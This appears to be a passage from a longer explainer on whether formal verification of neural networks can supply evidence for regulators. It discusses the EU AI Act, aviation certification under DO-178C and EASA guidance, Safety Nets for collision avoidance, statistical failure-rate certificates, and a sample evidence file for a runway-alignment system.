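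The refund program can't tell whether a customer deserves a refund, so the model could approve every request within the limits or reject every valid one. The model could also misinform a customer about their legal rights without attempting a payment. When a model gives medical advice, the text itself can cause harm. A program that blocked dangerous advice would have to judge what the text means for a particular patient, and a proof about that program would again need a precise definition of "harmful".

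## What evidence do regulators ask for, and can proofs supply it?

A regulator who receives a proof about a network has to decide which requirement it helps to meet. For high-risk systems in the EU, the main one is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

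Article 15 doesn't mention formal verification. If a developer reported a certified accuracy of 60% at an L2 radius of 0.5, an assessor would have no official figure to compare it with. Levy and Perl point out that providers largely certify their own systems, so the assessor is often the developer.

Harmonised standards should eventually supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request, and a system that follows the officially listed standard for a legal requirement is presumed to meet it. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper by Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) for the certification company TÜV Austria, describes this work as very complex and still under way, with no detailed scheme for assessing conformity in September 2025. The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters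 Into Force* that the duties for high-risk systems have since been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

One international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust, for example that its output stays within given limits for every input in a region. It doesn't set how robust a network has to be, so a developer could follow it and still choose a perturbation set too small to be useful.

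### How aviation gives credit for proofs

Aviation regulators have accepted proofs about ordinary software for more than a decade. Under DO-178C, a developer writes requirements for a program, breaks them into more detailed ones and links each to the code that implements it. Tests then show that the code meets the requirements. DO-333, a 2011 supplement, allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests.

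To get credit for a proof, the developer must justify every assumption and show that the method is sound. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still required, because the proof relies on a model of that computer.

Tests also help find code that no requirement calls for. The developer measures which parts of the program the tests ran. If the tests for all the requirements never run some of the code, either a requirement is missing or the code does something unintended. A developer who relies on proofs has to rule out unintended code in another way.

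Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that linking code to requirements and measuring unused code don't work for learned weights. In a hand-written smoke alarm, the instruction "sound if either reading is at least 5" corresponds to one requirement. The learned alarm from the first section instead has the weight 0.33, which affects the output whenever the first reading is above zero, but can't be traced to a requirement that makes it 0.33 rather than 0.34.

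Measuring which parts of the network a test runs is just as uninformative. A test at the readings (4, 2) activates all three of the alarm's units and gives an N of 4.04, so the alarm correctly stays silent. This test runs the entire network but doesn't reveal the false alarm at (4.9, 0). Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test can also give 100% coverage of a large network.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, asks how a developer can show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. A proof about the weights partly answers this question by ruling out one kind of bad behaviour over a whole set of inputs. The proof doesn't require anyone to know which weights would cause that behaviour, but someone must first think of the behaviour and specify it.

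### Guidance for systems that learn

The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through an amendment to EU aviation law. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, lists its proposals so far in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. The first, published in November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the part of the Act that includes Article 15. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

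EASA had set out the technical ideas in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It asks for:

- a measurable limit on how much worse a network does on new data;
- verification against the requirements;
- evidence that the network is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, which means the conditions in which it should work.

A draft third issue, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August, adds operations with no human present and systems that learn by trial and error.

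Aviation grades functions by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at level A or B. They also list formal methods among the kinds of evidence EASA may eventually accept.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. In an early one, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function. Collins described the network, its training data and its operating conditions, and supplied test results. The FAA then agreed on a method for showing compliance. None of the evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues list for this case is a formal proof. General rules may take longer, because the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft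 Policy Open for Comment* contained no drafts on any subject at the end of September 2026.

A joint standard that the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing, ED-324/ARP6983, could bring the two approaches together. It covers the data, training, verification and installation of a learned component. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first edition to cover only levels C and D.

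The FAA is concerned that this standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. It wants evidence about six characteristics of the trained model, and proofs suit some of them better than others.

| Characteristic | Can a proof supply the evidence? |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to changes in the input | Yes, within a stated input set |
| Behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions | Yes, for rules and input sets that someone can write down |
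| Precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Not needed, since running the network on the data measures it |
| Expected error in use | No, because it depends on how often each input occurs |
| Level of confidence | No, because it is a statistical measure |
| Completeness of the data | Only if someone can define the full range of inputs |

### A network that estimates bearing life

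EASA and Collins tried formal methods on an industrial network in the ForMuLA project and published their report in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The networks that Collins contributed to the verification competition also estimate remaining useful life.

According to Cofer, the team verified stability, robustness and monotonicity. In aviation guidance, "stability" means small changes around a known input don't cause large changes in the output, which is close to local robustness. "Robustness" refers to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. For a bearing, monotonicity could mean that a reading indicating more wear never raises the estimated life. The team used statistical methods to check data quality.

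EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help to meet several key objectives of the agency's concept paper, and that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. The report is evidence that a regulator can fit proofs into its own objectives. But the network it studied advises people on the ground, so its errors have much milder consequences than those of a network that steers an aircraft.

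Cofer expects regulators to approve two kinds of network first. Ordinary testing may be enough for networks whose failure would have minor effects. Networks whose inputs are a few well-defined sensor readings could qualify even at level A if the developer can justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Camera-based networks that perform critical tasks fit neither description, although perception is where machine learning helps most.

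Proofs can also reveal faults in the second kind. Cofer describes the use of the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. When both aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as intended. Under another set of conditions, it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

### Checking every point of a grid

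A developer may not need a verifier for a function with few inputs and a known right answer. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied simplified versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks Katz and colleagues had verified with Reluplex. A lookup table gives the correct advisory at every point of a grid of inputs, so Christensen, Stefani and colleagues compared the networks with the table at each one.

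A Safety Net combines a network with a list of its mistakes. The developer trains the network on the whole table, runs it on every grid point and stores the correct advisory for each point the network gets wrong. In use, the program rounds the input to the nearest grid point and returns the stored advisory if that point is in the list. Otherwise, it runs the network. The program therefore agrees with the table at every grid point.

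| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and list together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives. For example, the limit on how much worse the network does on new inputs is zero, because the grid contains every input the program will pass to it. The check is also easy to repeat on the flight computer. At the speed they measured on a desktop processor, running all 38.6 million points would take about half an hour.

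The guarantee applies to the rounded inputs, and rounding can matter. The horizontal system has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that moves its position by almost 800 feet. The original system interpolates between grid points instead of rounding. An earlier Safety Nets study covered continuous inputs by using verifiers to check whole boxes of inputs between the grid values, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

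The check also does not test whether the table is correct, so the Safety Net will reproduce any bad advice in it. Even a useless network would pass, because a longer list would cover its mistakes, so the guarantee comes from the exhaustive check rather than from anything the network has learned.

The study also does not establish that the network saves memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB that a table for the real system would need, but they simplified the task, for instance by fixing both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A plain list for the simplified task, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets take. The researchers present the work as a demonstration of the method, and a network might still save memory on the full task, which has about 1.2 billion points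 in each part of the horizontal system.

The method can't be extended to cameras. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, and no table gives the right answer for each.

### Counting failures instead

When nobody can check every input, a developer can estimate how often the network fails. The first section gave a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n independent trials without a failure. For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Getting the limit down to one failure in a billion therefore requires about three billion trials without a failure. If exactly one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 billion.

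Aviation regulators require that a critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Simulated hours are faster to collect, but they count only if the simulator produces conditions as often as they occur in real flights. For ordinary software, regulators use the severity of a failure to decide how rigorous the development, testing and review must be, instead of counting failures to establish the rate.

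Levy and Perl want to apply such limits to AI without requiring access to the weights. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances. The developer would then use RoMA, a tool that makes many disturbed copies of an input and records the highest score the model gives any wrong label on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong label would score above a threshold. It can therefore estimate the failure rate even if the sample contains no failures.

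That estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no samples to show whether the curve fits. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%, which is good accuracy for a failure rate of several percent but doesn't show that the tool can distinguish one failure in a billion from one in a million. The formal guarantee no longer holds when the scores fail the test for a normal distribution, as they often did when Levy and colleagues changed single characters in text for language models.

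A second tool covers a whole category of inputs by averaging the results for many inputs and adding a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, the exp(−2nt²) formula from the section on verified code. This formula requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, while the direct calculation from clean trials requires 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but at this target it makes the method unusable.

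Their example, an automatic braking system for cars, uses the limit of one in a billion per hour but contains no measurements. It also compares this hourly limit with a failure probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 in an hour, so the hourly and per-image probabilities can differ greatly.

Statistical certification works better when targets are less demanding, and certifiers already use it. TÜV Austria, which has audited several AI systems in production, requires a precise statistical definition of where the system will operate, minimum performance levels based on the risk, and a test on independent samples. Schweighofer and colleagues report that auditors often found poorly defined conditions of use and test data that had leaked into training.

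| | Proof over an input set | Statistical certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every input in the set | The failure rate for a stated distribution of inputs |
| Rare failures | Excluded within the set | A limit of p takes about 3/p clean trials |
| Deliberate attacks | Covered if they stay within the set | Not covered |
| Size of network | Limited by the verifier | Any network that the tester can run |
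| Definition of a failure | A formal specification | Any judgement that people can make reliably |
| Access to the weights | Full | None |

A developer can combine a proof with statistical evidence, but the statistics limit how low a failure rate the combination can support. Suppose a proof rules out every failure within a set of inputs, and 3,000 independent recordings from real use all fall within that set. Up to one input in a thousand could still lie outside it, where the proof doesn't apply. The combined evidence therefore limits the failure rate to one in a thousand, the same limit that 3,000 tests of the network without a failure would have given. The proof adds protection against attacks within the set, and the recordings remain useful after the network is retrained. To reach a failure rate of one in a billion, the system needs other safeguards, such as a second sensor or a pilot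 who can take over.

### A sample evidence file

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, describes a hypothetical landing aid. After touchdown, networks use camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line, and an autopilot steers the aircraft to the line. Paul and colleagues assume the system is a level A function.

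The file below is for a simpler imaginary system of the same kind. It has one camera, whose images the software reduces to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and one network, which estimates the distance from the centre line. A separate proof shows that the steering software keeps the aircraft on the runway as long as this estimate is always within 1.5 metres of the true distance.

| Item | Entry in the file | Who can check it | Access to the weights |
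|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The estimate is within 1.5 m of the true distance | Pilots and the regulator's engineers | None |
| Input set | Every image that a generator network can make for positions within 10 m of the centre line and headings within 5 degrees of it, on a dry runway in daylight | Anyone with new runway images and the use of the generator | None for the landing network |
| Noise model | Each pixel may differ from the generated image by up to 5% of its range, as it did in all of 3,000 independent landings | A test laboratory with its own camera and aircraft | None |
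| Verifier | Marabou, with its version and settings, proved an error of at most 1.42 m | Anyone who can run it again | Full, for both networks |
| Certificate | A tree of cases, which a separate program checked in exact arithmetic | Anyone who can run that program | Full, for both networks |
| Deployed version | Hashes of the weights and software, the processor model, and a rounding error of at most 0.01 m | Maintenance staff for the hashes, a specialist for the rounding error | None for the hashes, full for the rounding error |
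| Remaining assumptions | The camera stays in position, the centre line is visible, and the steering proof is correct | The regulator, the airline and the airports | None |

The proved error and the rounding error add up to 1.43 metres, which leaves 0.07 metres for any extra rounding error after a software update.

The 3,000 landings show, with 95% confidence, that at most one landing in a thousand has images outside the noise model. That bound is far too high for a level A function, so the regulator would also have to ask how the aircraft detects and responds to such images.

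### Access to the weights

Someone without the weights can still refute the property in this file by running the network on images from a landing where the true distance is known. If an image within the input set and noise model gives an error of 2 metres, the property is false. These tests can't confirm the property, because the set contains infinitely many images.

Checking the certificate requires the model's weights, because they appear in its inequalities. Levy and Perl consider this an insurmountable barrier for commercial models, whose developers keep the weights secret. It is less of a barrier in aviation, where regulators already review confidential designs and source code. For other products, an independent laboratory could run the checker on the developer's premises and publish the result with a hash of the weights. The regulator would then have to trust the laboratory instead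 of the developer.

Annex VII of the AI Act also lets an outside assessor obtain a trained model and its parameters if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Many high-risk systems never go through this procedure, because their providers do the assessment themselves. EASA advises aviation authorities to decide early what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they should leave to independent assessors.

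Regulators also need expertise that matches their access. In the sample file, checking the items that require the weights is mostly computation, and two laboratories should get the same result. The other items require knowledge of runways, cameras and weather, and experts may disagree about them. A regulator with full access to the weights but no camera expert could confirm the certificate and miss an unrealistic noise model.

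### Can a complete file mislead?

The sample file has an entry for every item, which can make it look more complete than it is. Suppose an airport repaints a runway and leaves temporary yellow lines beside the old centre line. The generator learned from images without such lines, so the input set doesn't contain them. The network might follow the wrong line even though the proof, certificate and hashes are all correct. An official who has read that a computer checked the proof may examine the remaining assumptions less carefully than they would a test report.

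The developer also chooses what to prove, so it can submit fifty valid proofs of easy properties and none of the one that matters. Even if the developer chooses honestly, Cofer's question about unintended behaviour remains open. If a regulator rewards proofs, developers may spend money on them that would have reduced the risk more if spent on test flights in bad weather.

Defenders of proofs can reply that test results depend on similar assumptions, which a report may never mention. A test score of 99.9% doesn't show how a system handles yellow lines if the test images had none. A proof requires the developer to write down the input set, so an airport engineer can read it and ask about temporary markings before the system is in use. Statistical certificates have the same weakness as proofs, since Levy and Perl accept that a badly chosen range of disturbances could certify a system against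 the wrong measure.

DO-333 gives a proof credit for particular objectives, not for the safety of the whole aircraft. Paul and colleagues organise their safety argument in a similar way, around three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approval. Intent means the specified behaviour is what the users need. Correctness means the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything else the system does is harmless.

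The reply is convincing if the regulator keeps these questions separate, but much weaker if the result is a single label such as "formally verified". A regulator can also make it harder for the developer to choose easy properties by fixing the property and input set before the developer starts, as Levy and Perl propose for failure rates. For the landing aid, the proof would then count as evidence of correctness within the stated input set. The regulator would need other evidence that 1.5 metres is the right limit and that the aircraft stays safe on a runway with temporary markings.
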